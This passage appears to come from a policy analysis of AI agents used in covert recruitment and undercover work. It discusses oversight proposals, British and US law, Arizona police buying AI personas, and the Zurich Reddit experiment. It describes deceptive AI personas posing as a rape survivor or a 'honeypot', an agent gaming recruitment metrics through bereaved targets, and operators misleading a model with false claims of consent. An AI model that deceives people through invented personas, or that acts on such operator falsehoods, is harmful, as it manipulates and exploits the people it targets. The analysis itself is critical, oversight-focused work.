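SCSP suggests reporting figures in the form "X operations, resulting in Y recruitments, with Z identified compliance issues (all remediated)". An agent that timed its recruitment letters to coincide with funerals would do well on this measure, because its recruitments would rise and no compliance issue would appear unless a rule prohibited this. These reports should also include how many people the agent approached, how many were recently bereaved or ill, and how many later said they had not understood the risk.

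SCSP names the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a possible auditor. Congress gave that board a role in overseeing counterterrorism, so it would probably need broader authority to examine the recruitment of a foreign scientist. The board is also politically fragile. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its Democratic members.

Congress would receive regular reports on the number of operations, the types of target and any compliance problems. SCSP also suggests Congress may need to pass a law requiring agencies to notify the intelligence committees when they use autonomous AI in operations. The committees would be the plan's only overseers outside the executive branch. But they would mostly see anonymised totals, and members answer to American voters, who may care little about how the CIA treats a foreign official.

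Under another proposal, the CIA would own the agent and lend it to bodies such as the FBI, with an agreement that set out who oversaw what. This would blur responsibility, because if the FBI's target came to harm from a habit the agent had learned in CIA training, each agency could blame the other. The agreement would need to say in advance which agency had to check for such habits.

None of these proposals gives the target anyone to complain to. That may be unavoidable in secret work, but it makes the choice of auditor more important. At least one auditor should have the job of asking what happened to the people the agent approached.

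### Whether software can be a source in British law

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 regulates the covert relationship itself. It defines a "covert human intelligence source" as a person who forms or maintains a relationship with someone for the hidden purpose of obtaining information. The term covers undercover officers as well as informers.

A senior official must authorise the use of such a source and must believe it is necessary and proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, led by a senior judge, inspects how public authorities use these powers. A police force needs a judicial commissioner's approval to keep an officer undercover for more than a year.

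An AI agent can't be a source under this law, because a source must be a person, and the legal definition of a person includes organisations but not programs. On one interpretation, only the software has a relationship with the target, so the authority might claim that it needs no authorisation. On another, the officer who operates the software forms the relationship through it, just as an officer might through a false online profile.

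The second interpretation is more convincing. The government's code of practice tells officials to consider authorisation whenever they interact online with people who can't be expected to know the officials' true identity. The law would protect very little if an authority could avoid it by having software write the messages. But the courts don't appear to have tested this point, and Parliament could remove the doubt by stating that a relationship conducted by software counts as one conducted by its operator.

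The law is clearer once someone agrees to become an informer. A person who holds an office, rank or position in the authority must have day-to-day responsibility for dealing with the informer and for the informer's security and welfare. Someone else must oversee how the authority uses the informer. Software could help with handling but could not take over that day-to-day responsibility.

Under the code, authorities should use vulnerable adults as sources only in exceptional circumstances. Using anyone under 18 requires authorisation from a more senior official than usual, and that authorisation lasts four months and must be reviewed monthly. An authority may never use a child under 16 to inform on a parent. These rules restrict whom an authority may use as a source, so they could come too late to protect someone an agent had already spent weeks befriending. They probably wouldn't cover the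 widower in case A either, because the code mainly defines vulnerable people as those whose age, illness or disability leaves them unable to look after or protect themselves.

After the scandal over undercover officers' relationships, national police guidance ruled out authorising sexual relationships as a tactic. Like Fabre's ban on sexual deception, that rule doesn't clearly cover a romance conducted entirely by message. British police could close the gap by forbidding any undercover persona, human or software, from declaring romantic love to a target.

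Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain. The restrictions on an AI agent recruiting a foreign official for MI6 would therefore depend heavily on what the minister wrote into the authorisation.

### AI personas for American police

Police in the United States have already bought software that resembles MARA. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media, working with *Wired*, published documents about Massive Blue, a New York company that sells Overwatch. The company offered police AI personas that could talk to suspects online and by text message. Its examples included a 14-year-old boy, a woman drawn to radical protest, and a young woman with parents from Yemen, a persona the company called a "honeypot".

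The sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas, paid for with a state grant against human trafficking. Yuma County, also in Arizona, paid $10,000 for a trial in 2023 and did not renew it, saying the product hadn't met its needs. When 404 Media published its report, Pinal County said the software had not yet led to any arrests. It declined to describe its personas, to avoid compromising investigations.

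The approvals that 404 Media documented were for spending public money. They did not show that a judge or an independent body had decided whom the personas could approach or what they could say. It is reasonable to keep a live investigation secret, but that doesn't justify keeping the general rules from the public, especially when the examples include a protest persona. Protest is legal, and people who fear that a sympathetic stranger may be police software have a reason to avoid protests.

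The software is easier to justify in child protection. Officers have long posed as children online to catch adults who try to abuse them, and a program could do this without endangering a real child. The suspect also makes the criminal proposal himself. Using a persona to befriend a lonely activist and wait to see whether she will suggest something illegal is much harder to defend.

American law offers limited protection. The Supreme Court held in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches doesn't protect someone who confides in a secret informer. But in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), it overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents, posing as various organisations, wrote to him for 26 months. The government had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before agents first contacted him.

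*Jacobson* is the more important precedent for software that can spend years trying to win over thousands of people at little cost. However, entrapment is a defence at trial, so it does not help someone whom the police befriend but never charge. It also would not help a source whom one country recruits and another prosecutes.

The reports do not describe any new legal limits as a result. Yuma based its decision not to renew on usefulness. A similar police force in the EU would now have to show that its personas complied with Article 5, and one in Britain would probably need authorisation for the relationships its personas formed.

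### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich asked for an ethical opinion before they used AI personas on strangers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models wrote more than 1,700 comments for these accounts. Some comments falsely presented their author as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model first estimated the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

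A faculty ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024. It called the forum study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to better justify their method, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee's opinion was only advisory, and the researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users or its volunteer moderators, although the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

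The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment. They argued that society needs to know how persuasive such software is before malicious people use it. Their argument has some merit, since paid participants in a laboratory know they are in a study. But the researchers could have measured the effect of good arguments without having a machine claim to be a rape survivor. Reading each comment provided little protection, because the people approving the comments wanted the experiment to work.

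They also misled the model by telling it in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. An intelligence service could do the same by telling an agent that its targets were volunteers in a training exercise. A model's trained values can't protect people if the model can't check what its operator tells it about them.

In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. The figure deserves caution because users had come to the forum to have their views challenged, and the commenters they credited with changing their minds were invented personas.

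The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators informed the users the following month. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying that the study had produced important insights and that the risks were minimal. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before researchers experiment on them.

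Switzerland is outside the EU, but the AI Act can apply to foreign systems whose output people use inside the EU. The Act might still have allowed the experiment, because it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives research on people's responses to deceptive AI as an example. The Zurich team used commercial models, so whether their system qualified is debatable. A separate exemption for testing products before they go on sale excludes tests in real-world conditions, so a company could not have relied on it to test a new persuasion product on the same forum.

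Under the guidelines, scientists doing exempt research should still follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law, including data protection. Much of the oversight therefore falls to ethics committees. Zurich's committee identified the main problems a year before the public did, but it had no power to make the researchers follow its advice.
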